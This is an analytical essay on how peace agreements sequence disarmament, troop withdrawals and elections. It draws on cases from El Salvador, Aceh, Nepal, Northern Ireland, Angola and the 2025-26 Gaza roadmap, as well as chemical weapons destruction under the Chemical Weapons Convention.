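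The FMLN agreed on condition that the government did too. The government instead suspended its own cuts to the army, citing doubts about the FMLN's weapons inventory and the timing of the purge. By now the dispute over land had stopped both sides from reducing their forces. Boutros-Ghali sent two senior envoys to San Salvador, who settled the matter in an exchange of letters with the president and the FMLN's command. The United Nations notes that these letters were the first to make certain steps by one side expressly conditional on specified steps by the other. The original timetable had only implied that link, and the FMLN had enforced it by halting its own reductions. Under the letters, the FMLN had to present a final inventory on 30 November and start destroying weapons the next day, and the government would resume dissolving army units once the UN had confirmed this.

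The war formally ended on 15 December. Through all these stoppages, neither side had broken the ceasefire.

The percentages were a poor measure of how much strength the FMLN had surrendered. The first group handed in mostly weapons in bad condition, and the second group's were passable. Good weapons arrived only with the third group, at the end of October, when the land deal was in place. The FMLN had sent home 40 percent of its people but kept much more than 60 percent of its useful firepower. This protected it from the government's delays but also gave the government a fair reason to distrust its lists.

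### The weapons under the garage

On 23 May 1993, explosions beneath a car repair shop outside Managua, Nicaragua, killed two people and exposed an arsenal hidden by the FMLN, the Salvadoran rebels. Los Angeles Times' *Rebels' Weapons Stash Jeopardizes Peace Process* (1993) listed 19 surface-to-air missiles and more than 2,000 assault rifles in five underground stores. Five months earlier, the UN had certified that the rebels had given up all their weapons. After the discovery, the FMLN's factions admitted to many more caches, for a total of 114 according to Peace Accords Matrix. UN officials quoted in Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons* counted 120 besides the one in Managua.

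Salvador Sánchez Cerén, who led the faction that owned the arsenal, wrote to Boutros-Ghali that distrust of the army had obliged the faction "to hide a last bargaining chip". Hidden weapons are poorly suited to bargaining because a government cannot respond to a threat it does not know about, though this one had long suspected that the caches existed. The weapons make more sense as insurance against an attack after demobilization, when the FMLN would have nothing left to withhold openly.

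The Security Council called the caches the gravest violation of the accords so far, but it agreed with Boutros-Ghali that stripping the FMLN of its status as a party could severely damage the peace process. The FMLN promised to disclose its remaining weapons, and ONUSAL finished verifying and destroying them that August.

The government completed the army purge a few weeks after the explosion, but the UN and the United States, whose aid depended on compliance, had been pressing for it anyway, so the timing does not show that the hidden missiles had worked. The commitments still outstanding after the FMLN disbanded its army fared worse. According to UN Peacekeeping, the new police force was severely short of equipment and had taken in military personnel, and a year after the October deal the land program had reached fewer than one in ten of its intended beneficiaries. By contrast, the government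 finished the army cuts nine months early.

### Aceh, 2005

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought for independence from Indonesia since 1976. It accepted self-government within Indonesia in Helsinki on 15 August 2005, eight months after the Indian Ocean tsunami devastated Aceh. GAM promised to demobilize 3,000 fighters and hand over its 840 weapons in four stages between 15 September and 31 December. Indonesia would withdraw the soldiers and police it had sent in from elsewhere, also in four stages, and keep 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in the province. Each withdrawal would follow as soon as monitors had verified the matching stage of disarmament.

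The monitors came from the unarmed Aceh Monitoring Mission, which the European Union ran with Norway, Switzerland and five Southeast Asian countries. Its figures, with troop numbers rounded, show how evenly the exchange went.

| Stage | Weapons handed in | Accepted | Rejected | Soldiers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 279 | 243 | 36 | about 6,700 |
| October | 291 | 233 | 58 | about 6,100 |
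| November | 286 | 222 | 64 | about 5,600 |
| December | 162 | 142 | 20 | about 7,600 |
| Total | 1,018 | 840 | 178 | about 26,000 |

Nearly 6,000 police left as well. An opinion piece in The National, an Emirati newspaper, cites these matching tranches as a model for Gaza.

Many of GAM's guns were homemade, so the two sides could easily have quarrelled over what counted as a weapon. The mission accepted a gun only if it had a steel barrel and chamber and could fire lethal ammunition. It rejected 178 guns that failed this test, and GAM had to replace them. Indonesia also disputed about 70 of the guns the mission had accepted, but the mission still counted them and the withdrawals continued. Under the Helsinki agreement, the head of the mission could give a binding ruling on a dispute after talking to both parties. If that failed, the decision passed to Martti Ahtisaari, the former Finnish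 president who chaired the organization that had mediated the talks.

This worked partly because the negotiators linked only weapons and troop withdrawals, which were easy to count and could be completed in stages lasting days. The negotiators left the slower political promises out of the exchange. Indonesia had promised Aceh a law on self-government by 31 March 2006 but did not pass it until July, half a year after GAM gave up its declared weapons. GAM was then relying on a president who wanted the deal to succeed, and on the monitors and donors still in the province. It also faced 14,700 soldiers, so even a perfectly matched exchange had not left it able to defend itself.

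### Destroying chemical weapons by percentage

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, obliged states to destroy stockpiles that had taken decades to build. None wanted to give up its chemical weapons first while a rival still had a large stockpile. The convention's annex on verification therefore sets an order of destruction meant to preserve the "undiminished security" of every member during the process. The order also aims to build confidence early and give states time to gain experience.

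Each state had to declare its stockpile, let inspectors check it, and destroy fixed percentages of its most dangerous weapons by the third, fifth, seventh and tenth years. The United States declared about 27,800 tonnes of chemical agent and Russia about 40,000, so equal percentage cuts would have kept Russia's stockpile at about 1.4 times America's.

| Share destroyed | Deadline | United States | Russia |
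|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | April 2000 | On time | April 2003 |
| 20 percent | April 2002 | July 2001 | April 2007 |
| 45 percent | April 2004 | June 2007 | Late 2009 |
| 100 percent | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

The ratio did not hold. In the middle of 2007, Russia had roughly 32,000 tonnes left, about twice as much as the United States, yet the United States kept destroying its weapons. The convention did not allow one member to stop because another was late. Members could ask for more time, but only until April 2012. By then, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia about 62 percent. The other members had already decided to let both continue, with closer reporting and inspection, instead of punishing them.

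The delays had mostly practical causes. Safe destruction was slow and very expensive, Americans living near the depots objected to incinerators, and Russia relied on foreign money. Neither government had much military use for the weapons, some of which were leaking, and both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The convention is therefore good evidence that a calendar without strict linkage can survive long delays, but much weaker evidence that a party which depends on its weapons for survival would keep destroying them while its rival fell behind.

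### Gaza, 2025 to 2026

The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 was the first phase of President Trump's 20-point plan, which the UN Security Council endorsed that November. The plan calls for Hamas to disarm and Israel to withdraw, but each has insisted that the other move first.

Israel demands complete disarmament before withdrawal. Defence Minister Israel Katz repeated on 18 November 2026 that Israeli forces would not leave until Hamas was dismantled and Gaza demilitarized, according to The National's *Israel and Hamas failing to meet Gaza ceasefire commitments* (2026). *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump's Board of Peace*, published by the pro-Israel news agency JNS, presents the Israeli argument that withdrawing earlier would give up military leverage while Hamas could still fight.

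Hamas wants the reverse, so each side is asking the other to go through a window of vulnerability first. Hamas has made giving up its weapons conditional on a permanent ceasefire, a full Israeli withdrawal and the delivery of humanitarian commitments, according to Rasheed's Gulf News report, *Gaza disarmament agreement* (2026).

The Board of Peace, a US-led body that Trump set up to oversee the plan, announced a compromise on 30 and 31 July 2026. Its 15-point roadmap, which appears in The National's *Read Gaza Board of Peace's Hamas disarmament plan in full* (2026), sets out this sequence:

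1. Israel completes its remaining ceasefire commitments, above all an end to military operations, and Hamas and the other Palestinian factions end theirs.
2. A committee of Palestinian technocrats enters Gaza to take over government and policing, and an international stabilization force deploys between it and the Israeli army.
3. The committee gradually puts heavy weapons into storage and closes arms workshops, depots and tunnels. Israel withdraws in phases linked to this work, and other armed militias disarm too.
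4. By the end, only the committee holds or controls weapons in Gaza. It licenses personal firearms under Palestinian law, and nobody hands any weapons to Israel.

A verification committee must certify each phase before the next begins. Its members are to come from the Board, the stabilization force and the deal's guarantors (Egypt, Qatar, Turkey and the United States).

The roadmap's sponsors described the timing of Israel's withdrawal differently. Trump announced that Israeli forces would leave once disarmament was complete, according to Xinhua's *Hamas, Palestinian factions agree on Gaza disarmament roadmap* (2026). Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy for Gaza, wrote that withdrawal must move "in lockstep with decommissioning", as quoted in JNS's *Board of Peace, Mladenov hail ‘historic’ agreement on Hamas disarmament*. The published text supports Mladenov, since it provides for phased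 withdrawal alongside the handovers. But it does not specify how many weapons must be handed over for each phase of withdrawal, which was to be set in a timetable due within 14 days of all parties approving the roadmap.

Hamas accepted the roadmap, but Israel did not, so the condition for starting the 14-day clock was not met. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his cabinet on 9 August that the army would not withdraw before Hamas had really disarmed. Israeli critics also object that the roadmap treats heavy and light weapons differently and leaves the stored arms inside Gaza, in Palestinian hands. The Board replies that someone must be there to receive and guard the weapons, and that Israel would not lose any territory by letting the committee in.

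In November, the Board reported to the Security Council that both sides were failing to meet their commitments. It blamed Israel for continued strikes and for withholding decisions on the new police, and Hamas for continued military activity. In The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*, Josh Gruenbaum, a senior adviser to the Board, told Israelis to ask their government why demilitarization had not begun. Meanwhile, Israeli troops launched their first publicly announced ground offensive since the ceasefire.

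On 29 November, Israel's security cabinet approved the entry of the stabilization force. As of 1 December, Israel had not admitted the Palestinian committee, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza 'turning point'*. The same analysis casts doubt on whether Hamas would disarm even if both arrived. Hamas's leader, Khalil al-Hayya, had just renewed the group's pledge to continue fighting Israel, and the foreign troops are not expected to take weapons by force. Nobody can test whether Hamas would disarm while the steps due beforehand remain incomplete. The Board of Peace has made a similar complaint, writing that each day of Israeli strikes postpones the test of Hamas's promise.

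### Does linkage protect the weaker side?

The linkage protected the FMLN for a while. If the rebels had kept to the calendar, they would have finished disarming on 31 October 1992 with hardly any of the promised land. By stopping at 40 percent, they obtained a land agreement in about two weeks and a new timetable soon afterwards, though the war ended six weeks late. But stopping gave them leverage only while they had fighters left to withhold. The last fighters went home on 15 December, when the purge was unfinished and the new police had not deployed. For the linkage to protect the rebels fully, the government's slower promises would have had to come due before the final fifth left the camps. Smaller stages can reduce the gain from a single default, but they would not have removed this need.

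Linkage also gave the Salvadoran government a reason to stop, so a dispute over farmland delayed unrelated army cuts. The agreement survived, largely because the parties had given the UN a role in changing the dates and accepted its proposals when they were stuck. In Aceh, the monitors could decide on a doubtful rifle themselves, and GAM could replace it the same week. Gaza's verification committee can extend the deadline for preparing the timetable, but it cannot make a party approve the roadmap. Under strict linkage, refusing the first step blocks all the later ones, including steps that both sides might have been willing to take.

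JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026) reports that Mladenov told the Security Council on 30 November that "neither party may treat the other's delay as license for its own inaction". The chemical weapons states followed that rule and could bear the risk, but it is much harder to follow for a party that expects an attack. The rule could work for duties within a single phase, such as stopping strikes and admitting aid, but the roadmap also forbids anyone to move to the next phase until the committee has certified the current one.

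These agreements differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of linkage. The FMLN had fought the army to a stalemate, GAM was much weaker than Indonesia, and Hamas and Israel do not accept each other's existence. Whether the ceasefire holds when other steps are late looks important for anyone designing an agreement. In El Salvador it did, so the parties could stop for weeks and only delay the process. In Gaza, ending military operations is one of the overdue steps, and people are killed while the parties wait.

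## Storing weapons under monitoring instead of surrendering them

A schedule of matched steps protects the weaker side only while it has weapons left to withhold. Negotiators in Nepal and Northern Ireland partly solved this problem by having the weaker side put its weapons in stores that its fighters could reach and outsiders monitored. The fighters could retrieve their guns if the other side attacked, but they couldn't do so for any other reason without the other side finding out.

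Each side should be able to rearm quickly, but its rival should find out even sooner, in time to react. Neither side can then attack without warning, though both can still fight.

### The containers in Nepal

Nepal's Maoists went to war in 1996 to replace the monarchy with a communist state. About 15,000 people had died by the time they and the government made peace in November 2006. On 8 December the two sides signed a further agreement, the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (PA-X Peace Agreements Database, 2006).

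The Maoist fighters would move into seven main camps, each with three smaller ones within two hours' drive, and would stay under their own officers. At each main camp, they would put their weapons in containers behind a locked fence, with a list of every weapon's type, calibre and serial number. The UN supplied the container locks, a device on each door to register openings, and a camera that its staff monitored day and night from an office in the camp. Opening a door without first switching off a safety button would set off sirens in the UN office and the camp commander's office. UN monitors could inspect the stores without warning, but only with a Maoist representative present.

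Each container had a single lock, and the Maoist camp commander held the key. He could open the container whenever he liked, but doing so set off a siren. People often call this a dual-key system, which wrongly suggests that the Maoists and the UN each held a key and neither could open a container alone. The siren mattered more than the lock. A second lock would probably have changed little, since a padlock cannot hold back a camp of two or three thousand fighters for long.

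The Nepal Army had to stay in barracks and store as many weapons as the Maoists did, under the same conditions. In April 2007, UN teams spent three days locking up 2,855 of the army's weapons at a barracks in Kathmandu. The weapons were similar in type to the Maoists', according to UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process*. An army commander kept the key, according to The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* (2007).

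Each side stored 2,855 weapons, which was 82 percent of what the Maoists had declared. The army had roughly 90,000 soldiers, so it gave up at most a few percent of its arsenal and could have attacked without opening a container. Other rules gave the Maoists more protection. UN monitors could visit any barracks, and the army needed approval 48 hours ahead for troop movements and flights. A committee of UN, army and Maoist members gave that approval by consensus, so on paper the Maoists had a veto. The notice rule for flights over the camps was especially useful, because the camps gathered the guerrillas and their guns where the army could easily find them.

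Nepal's army could still leave its barracks to guard borders, banks, airports and important people, and the UN mission could report violations but not punish them. By the start of 2008, the mission had 186 arms monitors and had opened 71 investigations with the two armies, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2008).

### How many fighters, how many guns

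The UN mission, UNMIN, registered everyone who came to the camps and then interviewed them. It excluded anyone who was under 18 on 25 May 2006 or joined the Maoist army after that date. The table combines the results in UNMIN's *Registration and Verifications of combatants and weapons 2007* (2007) with later figures from Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organization.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
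| Registered in 2007 | 32,250 |
| Did not come to the interview | 8,640 |
| Excluded as minors | 2,973 |
| Excluded as late recruits | 1,035 |
| Verified as Maoist fighters | 19,602 |
| Missing when the camps began to close in 2011 | 2,456 |
| Dead, suspended or deserted by then | 94 |
| Returned to civilian life | 15,630 |
| Joined the Nepal Army | 1,422 |

The Maoists registered 3,475 weapons, and there were nearly six verified fighters for each one. They stored 2,855 in the containers and kept 524 for camp guards and 96 to protect their leaders, according to UNMIN's *Registration and storage of Nepal Army weapons begins* (2007).

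This low ratio raised suspicion. The army gave the UN a list of 3,430 weapons that it said the Maoists had taken from the state's forces. Yet UNMIN's breakdown of the registered weapons includes 233 homemade guns and 55 locally made mortars, so at least 240 weapons on the army's list never reached the camps. The Maoists may have lost some of them in battle. The mission also expressed concern in 2007 about reports of Maoist arms and fighters outside the camps, according to UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms*.

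Nepal had postponed demobilization as well as disarmament, so the Maoist fighters were still organized in units under their commanders. These fighters probably contributed more to the Maoists' strength than the guns did.

### A one-year arrangement that lasted five

Within weeks, in February 2007, some fighters left the camps, and their commanders said the fighters needed work and lodging. The head of the UN mission, Ian Martin, called this a "clear breach" in UN News' *Nepal* (2007), but the weapons storage stayed in place, even when the Maoists left the government that September and the parties postponed the election for a second time.

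Nepal finally voted in April 2008 with both armies intact, and the Maoists won. Many specialists consider it dangerous to hold an election before dealing with the armies. The UN had intended the weapons storage to build confidence until that election. Afterwards, the parties could not agree on how many Maoists should join the army, and the weapons containers remained in place.

The mission was planned for 12 months but lasted four years. Its last head, Karin Landgren, advised the parties to settle the future of the fighters instead of copying the monitoring system, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Outgoing Representative in Nepal Spells Out Stark Choices* (2011). The success of the storage may have contributed to the delay, because with little risk of a surprise attack, neither side had an urgent reason to make a painful compromise about its army.

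The monitoring also became less even. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2010), the parties had an unwritten understanding about the army's confinement to barracks, and the mission could not get them to explain its scope. Ten days before the mission left in January 2011, the parties had not agreed who would watch the stores. The prime minister's office wanted to end monitoring of the army, and the Maoists objected. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, reported that a last-minute deal gave the job to a committee of all the main parties and the monitoring equipment to the government. When the Maoists formally placed their fighters under the committee on 22 January, their commanders kept the keys to the stores.

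The commanders began handing over the keys on 1 September 2011, days after a Maoist, Baburam Bhattarai, became prime minister. Nepali Times reported that three of the seven camps were late because their commanders had not heard in time. According to The Hindu, Mohan Baidya, who led the party's hardliners, told a television channel that the keys should have been handed over only after a deal on how many fighters would join the army and on what terms. El Salvador's rebels had reasoned in much the same way when they stopped demobilizing because of a dispute over land. But Bhattarai's wing had less need to hold on to the keys because it now ran the government it had once feared.

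That November, the parties agreed that up to 6,500 fighters could join a special directorate of the army, according to The Hindu's *‘One country two armies’ situation ends in Nepal*. At first, 9,702 asked to join. In April 2012 the Nepal Army took over the remaining camps and the containers, and most of the volunteers changed their minds. Peace Accords Matrix links this partly to a selection process the volunteers found disrespectful and partly to the party's decision to let the army run their camps.

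Only 1,422 of the former Maoist fighters joined the Nepal Army. Nearly all the rest took a cash payment of 500,000 to 800,000 rupees, then about $5,000 to $8,000, and just six chose the training programme that foreign donors preferred. The donors had refused to fund the cash payments because mixing money, guns and former fighters had ended badly in other countries, so Nepal's treasury paid.

The delay was hardest on the people in the camps. Fighters spent about five years there, at first with poor housing and health care. The agreement required that minors be discharged immediately, but the minors still in the camps did not leave until early 2010. The government paid allowances based on the number of fighters in the camps, and after 2,456 of them disappeared, a political quarrel broke out over where the money had gone.

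In return, Nepal had no new civil war, despite violations of the peace process such as the breach of February 2007. Conciliation Resources writes that there were no violations, which is too generous. The Maoists also had time to become an ordinary party. When they fell to third place in the 2013 election, they no longer had an army, and they kept to the settlement. The containers were not the only reason. In *Electing Peace*, the political scientist Aila Matanock also credits foreign pressure and incentives, including a trust fund for the Maoists.

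### The IRA's inspected dumps

In Northern Ireland, the dispute over who should move first began before there was a settlement to carry out. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought for decades to end British rule, declared a ceasefire in August 1994. The British government wanted the IRA to give up some weapons before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join full negotiations. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, did not want to bargain with a party whose allies could resume bombing if they disliked the outcome. The IRA saw the demand as a call for surrender. A token handover would have done little to weaken it militarily, but it would have gained only Sinn Féin's entry to the talks in return.

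An international commission led by George Mitchell, a former US senator, concluded in January 1996 that the armed groups would not disarm before talks and suggested that they disarm during the talks. In February the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people. Sinn Féin joined the talks in September 1997, after a second ceasefire, although the IRA had not given up any weapons. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set a two-year target for disarmament but did not clearly make it a condition for taking office. Unionists and republicans therefore disagreed about whether Sinn Féin could enter government before the IRA disarmed. In February 2000 the British government suspended the new power-sharing government after ten weeks because the IRA had not begun to disarm.

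As a compromise, the IRA promised in May 2000 to put its arms beyond use eventually and to let two outsiders inspect some of its hidden dumps in the meantime. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, who later mediated in Aceh, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had negotiated the end of apartheid for the African National Congress. Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa's *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000) said they had ensured that the weapons "cannot be used without our detection".

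The inspectors did not say how they would detect tampering, though the Mail & Guardian speculated about a wax seal, an electric current or concrete. The newspaper also reported that the IRA drove the inspectors to the weapons in a vehicle with blacked-out windows. This secrecy protected the IRA, because an open inspection would have shown the British army where to find the weapons, but it also meant that unionists had to trust the inspectors.

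The IRA had chosen which dumps to show, so the inspections revealed nothing about the others. The inspectors also came rarely. They reported on their second visit in October 2000 but could not return until the following May, because an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease had restricted travel (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001, *Report on the Third Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*). They found the dumps untouched. But unless the seals sent a signal, the IRA could have emptied a dump in November and had about six months before anyone noticed, whereas in Nepal a siren would have sounded at once.

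David Trimble, the unionist who headed the power-sharing government, called the inspections a confidence-building measure and "not the permanent solution" in The Irish Times. He asked for a timetable for disposing of the weapons. The IRA's offer helped restore his government in May 2000, but he resigned in July 2001, a month after the third favorable inspection report, because the IRA had not started disposing of its weapons. It put a first batch beyond use that October.

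The IRA put its last batch of weapons beyond use in September 2005. John de Chastelain, the retired Canadian general who led the independent disarmament commission, said the weapons were now "permanently inaccessible or permanently unusable", according to PBS's *Irish Republican Army Gets Rid of Weapons Arsenal* (2005). A Catholic priest and a Protestant minister watched the work with him. All three believed that the whole arsenal had gone, but The Independent noted that nobody knew exactly how much the IRA had owned. The commission could see what the IRA put beyond use, but it had to rely on government intelligence to judge whether anything was left.

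The IRA finished disarming in 2005, 11 years after its 1994 ceasefire. By then Sinn Féin was the largest Irish nationalist party in Northern Ireland, the government had reformed the police, and most IRA prisoners were free. The IRA relied on its weapons for protection much less than it had in 1995, which made them easier to give up.

### Should a side keep a secret reserve?

If the IRA did keep a few guns, this may have done no harm. Joanna Spear, a scholar of arms control, suggested in a chapter of *Ending Civil Wars* (2002) that limited deception about disarmament can make a settlement more stable. A faction with a few hidden weapons feels less exposed, so it is more likely to carry out the rest of the deal.

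Hiding weapons is risky because discovery could end the peace. Suppose rebels think there is a 10 percent chance that the government will attack once they disarm. A hidden reserve would reduce their loss in an attack from 100 to 60, so it is worth 4 to them. If discovery would destroy a peace worth 50, hiding weapons makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below 8 percent. But if the rebels think the chance of an attack is 50 percent, the reserve is worth 20, and they will accept up to a 40 percent chance of discovery. Very frightened rebels will therefore take a serious risk of wrecking the peace even if they want it to last. If the government finds their rifles, it cannot tell whether the rebels hid them for defence or for an attack.

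El Salvador's peace survived the discovery of the FMLN's caches, with the UN's help, but in Angola, cheating on disarmament was part of a slide back into war. Spear's argument is most convincing for a reserve big enough to protect a few leaders or delay an attack, but too small to start a war. Yet a group could usually declare a reserve that small. The Maoists openly kept 620 guns for their guards and leaders, which gave them some of the security of a secret cache without the danger of discovery.

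### Storage, disabling and destruction compared

Disabling a weapon is a middle option between locking it up and destroying it. For example, a party can remove a rifle's bolt and store the bolt elsewhere. The times in the table are rough judgements because they vary widely with the weapon and with how easily a party can buy another.

| Method | Time to reverse | Chance that the rival notices | Reassurance for the owner | Reassurance for the rival |
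|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked store with a live alarm | Minutes | Very high while monitors are present | High | Moderate, if it can react quickly |
| Sealed dump with occasional inspections | Hours or days | High, but perhaps only months later | High | Low |
| Disabling, with key parts stored elsewhere | Hours with spare parts, weeks or longer without | Uncertain, because small parts are easy to hide | Moderate | Moderate |
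| Destruction | Weeks for smuggled rifles, years for complex weapons | Depends on watching borders and factories | Low | High for declared weapons, none for hidden ones |

Whether storage reassures a rival depends on what the rival could do after an alarm. Nepal's army still had nearly all its weapons, so a few minutes' warning was very useful. A government that had also locked up most of its guns would have to race the rebels to rearm, and either side might open its own containers in response to a false alarm. Switched-off AI chips pose a similar problem, because their owner can turn them back on.

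Stored weapons also need continued monitoring. When UNMIN left Nepal, monitoring that both sides had accepted for four years nearly ended within days. Destroyed rifles would not have needed monitoring. But destroying rifles achieves less where new ones are cheap, because the owner gives up immediate protection and the rival still has to watch for replacements.

A party could store its weapons first and destroy them once it has other protection. To keep storage from continuing indefinitely, the agreement would have to name the event that triggers destruction, such as former rebels taking up their posts in a joint army. Nepal's agreement contained no such trigger for the Maoists' rifles, and the IRA opened its arms dumps to inspectors without one.

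## Holding elections before or after armies are disbanded

An election after a civil war turns two parties that have been bargaining as rough equals into a government and an opposition, on a date known in advance. The timing of disarmament determines whether the loser can still reject the result by force. Nepal's Maoists still had an army when they won the 2008 election, so it is unknown what they would have done with it if they had lost.

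Suppose controlling the government is worth 100 to a rebel party, and losing the election would leave it with a few seats in parliament, worth 10. If it still has its army, it has a 40 percent chance of winning a new war, in which it would suffer losses of 10. Fighting is then worth 30, so the party rejects its defeat. Once most of its fighters have gone home, its chance of winning a war falls to 15 percent, fighting is worth only 5, and the party accepts the seats. Power-sharing could have the same effect without disarmament. If the loser were sure of a third of the cabinet, worth 35, it would have no reason to fight even with its army intact.

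But the party has to decide whether to disarm before it knows who will win. If it has an even chance at the polls, the election is worth 65 to it if it is still armed and 55 if it has disarmed, so it would rather vote before disarming. Once disarmed, it also depends on the government to hold an honest election. If returning to war now is worth 30 and a stolen or cancelled vote would leave it with 10, it should return to war rather than disarm first whenever it puts the chance of such a vote above about 56 percent.

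### Angola's fixed date

Angola's MPLA government had fought UNITA rebels since independence from Portugal in 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba helped the government, while the United States and South Africa helped UNITA. President José Eduardo dos Santos and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, signed the Bicesse Accords on 31 May 1991. Portugal mediated the talks, and the United States and the Soviet Union observed them.

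The United Nations' *Peace Accords for Angola* (1991) schedules elections between 1 September and 30 November 1992. Portugal and the superpowers recommended September, partly because it falls in the dry season and partly to save money on monitoring the ceasefire. Before the vote, the parties had to demobilize all troops outside the new Angolan Armed Forces, which would then be the only force. Its army would have 40,000 soldiers, half from each side, and the air force and navy would bring the total to about 50,000.

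Angola was therefore supposed to disarm before voting, but the accords set no rule for what would happen if the armies still existed on the election date. A joint commission of the government and UNITA had the final say on violations and decided by consensus, so each side could block a ruling against itself. IEEI's *Lessons from Angola* argues that this left the commission without direction or leadership and made non-compliance worse.

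The timetable also made election day the deadline for abolishing both armies, closing the camps and completing the joint force. The bodies that monitored the ceasefire would dissolve then too, and the UN mission's mandate ran only until the day after the voting. If UNITA had complied fully and lost, it would have had no army of its own and no monitors just as its rival won control of the state. UNITA's former fighters would have made up half the soldiers in the new army, but they would have taken orders from a government it had failed to defeat.

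Both sides quickly fell behind schedule. All their troops were due in the assembly camps by 1 August 1991, but by 22 October only 68,666 of the government's 115,640 soldiers and 26,968 of UNITA's 49,800 had arrived, according to Peace Accords Matrix. The table shows their progress by September 1992.

| Due before the vote | Position in September 1992 |
|---|---|
| Government discharges its surplus troops | 54,737 discharged by 2 September |
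| UNITA discharges its surplus troops | 7,257 discharged by 2 September |
| Joint armed forces complete | 19 percent formed by 2 September |
| Weapons in storage | Most stored, but both sides kept large stockpiles |
| UNITA members join the police | 642 trained and enrolled by election day |

Peace Accords Matrix reports that the government had discharged 45 percent of its forces and UNITA 24 percent. The UNITA figure is correct only if it excludes the 20,000 fighters due to join the new army. UNITA had discharged about 15 percent of all the fighters it had in 1991.

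UNITA had looked like the more obedient side for much of the year. At the beginning of August, 85 percent of its troops were confined to camps, compared with 37 percent of the government's. But UNITA was keeping its units together in the camps, while the government's were falling apart. The Independent described soldiers besieging planes around the country to escape their assembly points. On 27 September, two days before the vote, the two sides declared both armies "formally extinct" and created the joint force. By 7 October the government had discharged 96,620 soldiers, about 80 percent of its target. UNITA had discharged a much lower share, and those men soon took up arms again.

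The UN mission, UNAVEM II, could do little about this. It had 350 unarmed military observers, whose job was to check that joint teams from the two armies were monitoring the ceasefire properly. There were some 46 assembly areas, so each had an average of at most seven or eight observers. Africa Portal's *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023) says that Namibia had received ten times as many UN personnel in 1989. It also reports that the observers in Angola privately admitted they did not know whether all the troops were coming in, and that they suspected both sides of preparing arms caches.

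Far more resources went into the voting. UN Peacekeeping lists 12 utility helicopters for the mission in October 1991 and 45 for the election, when the UN also fielded 400 electoral observers. The poll was therefore well run, but the country still had two armies. More than 91 percent of registered voters took part on 29 and 30 September. The MPLA won 54 percent of the vote for parliament and UNITA 34 percent. Dos Santos took 49.57 percent of the presidential vote and Savimbi 40.07 percent, which meant a second round.

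On 3 October, UNITA began alleging massive fraud. Within days, 11 of its former generals had left the new army, including the man who had commanded UNITA's forces. Investigators visited all 18 provinces and found no conclusive evidence of fraud large enough to change the result, and the head of the UN mission, Margaret Anstee, called the elections "generally free and fair". After the official results were announced on 17 October, UNITA began seizing municipalities. By 23 November it held 57 of the country's 164, according to Peace Accords Matrix.

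The government also used force. Conciliation Resources' *Why did Bicesse and Lusaka fail* describes a "pre-emptive coup" at the end of October, in which the government accused UNITA of trying to seize the capital, Luanda, and attacked the group there and in several provincial cities. Thousands of people reportedly died in three days, nearly all of them connected with UNITA, including some of its political and military leaders. The government had also built up a special police force before the vote, so it had not relied on the accords either.

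Angola's government had let most of its regular army dissolve, but UNITA had not. This left the state exposed rather than the rebels, and UNITA had a considerable advantage at first in the war that followed. An estimated 200,000 people had died by late 1994.

### Why nobody postponed the vote

Conciliation Resources argues that the organizers treated the election date as fixed even though the minimum conditions for a safe election did not exist. It puts much of the blame on the United States, which expected UNITA to win and saw the peace process largely as UNITA's route to power. An early vote and a small, cheap UN mission suited that expectation. UNITA had turned down a coalition government before the election because it did not want to lose support by sharing responsibility for governing. The MPLA therefore controlled the administration, the money and the state media during the campaign.

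By the same account, UNITA had no bargaining power apart from its army, so it was unlikely to disband it before knowing the election result. Keeping its weapons so openly also frightened voters, which may have helped the MPLA win. UNITA then used its army to reject the result.

IFES's *Angola Presidential and Legislative Elections, September 29-30 1992*, the report of one foreign observer delegation, calls the vote a successful way of choosing political representatives. But with no ceasefire in sight six months after the vote, it also says any future election should require a working truce and arrangements for demobilization. Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, had already named incomplete demobilization and the late formation of the joint army among the root causes of the collapse, along with the lack of a neutral police force and the state's absence from much of the country.

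### Lusaka changed the order and failed too

The two sides tried again with the Lusaka Protocol of November 1994, after a year of talks. According to ReliefWeb, its drafters set out to correct the faults of Bicesse. They replaced the rigid timetable for demobilization with a flexible one, added power-sharing and gave the UN enough troops and money to carry out the deal. The unfinished presidential election would wait until after demobilization.

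UNITA still did not disarm. Two years after the signing, the United Nations (1996) was tracking tasks that UNITA had yet to complete. The ceasefire lasted until December 1998. The war ended in 2002, when Savimbi died in battle and the government defeated UNITA. Angola did not vote again until 2008.

The collapse of the Lusaka agreement weakens the argument that the 1992 war broke out because the election was held too soon. No election triggered this second collapse. Lusaka also offered shared power and a much larger UN force, so several of the other usual explanations do not apply either. Savimbi may have been unwilling to accept anything less than the presidency. If so, delaying the 1992 election would have postponed the war or moved it to the moment when UNITA had to disband its last good units.

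But Lusaka did not test a late election either, because Angola never reached one. Scheduling demobilization first did not make UNITA demobilize. Under Bicesse, UNITA could keep its army until the vote and still have a chance of winning the presidency, whereas Lusaka required it to disarm first, facing a government that was by then winning the war and had killed UNITA leaders in the capital two years earlier. This was Walter's commitment problem, and moving the vote did not solve it.

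UNITA could also pay for another war by selling diamonds, so it had less to lose from being cut out of the peace than most rebel groups would have.

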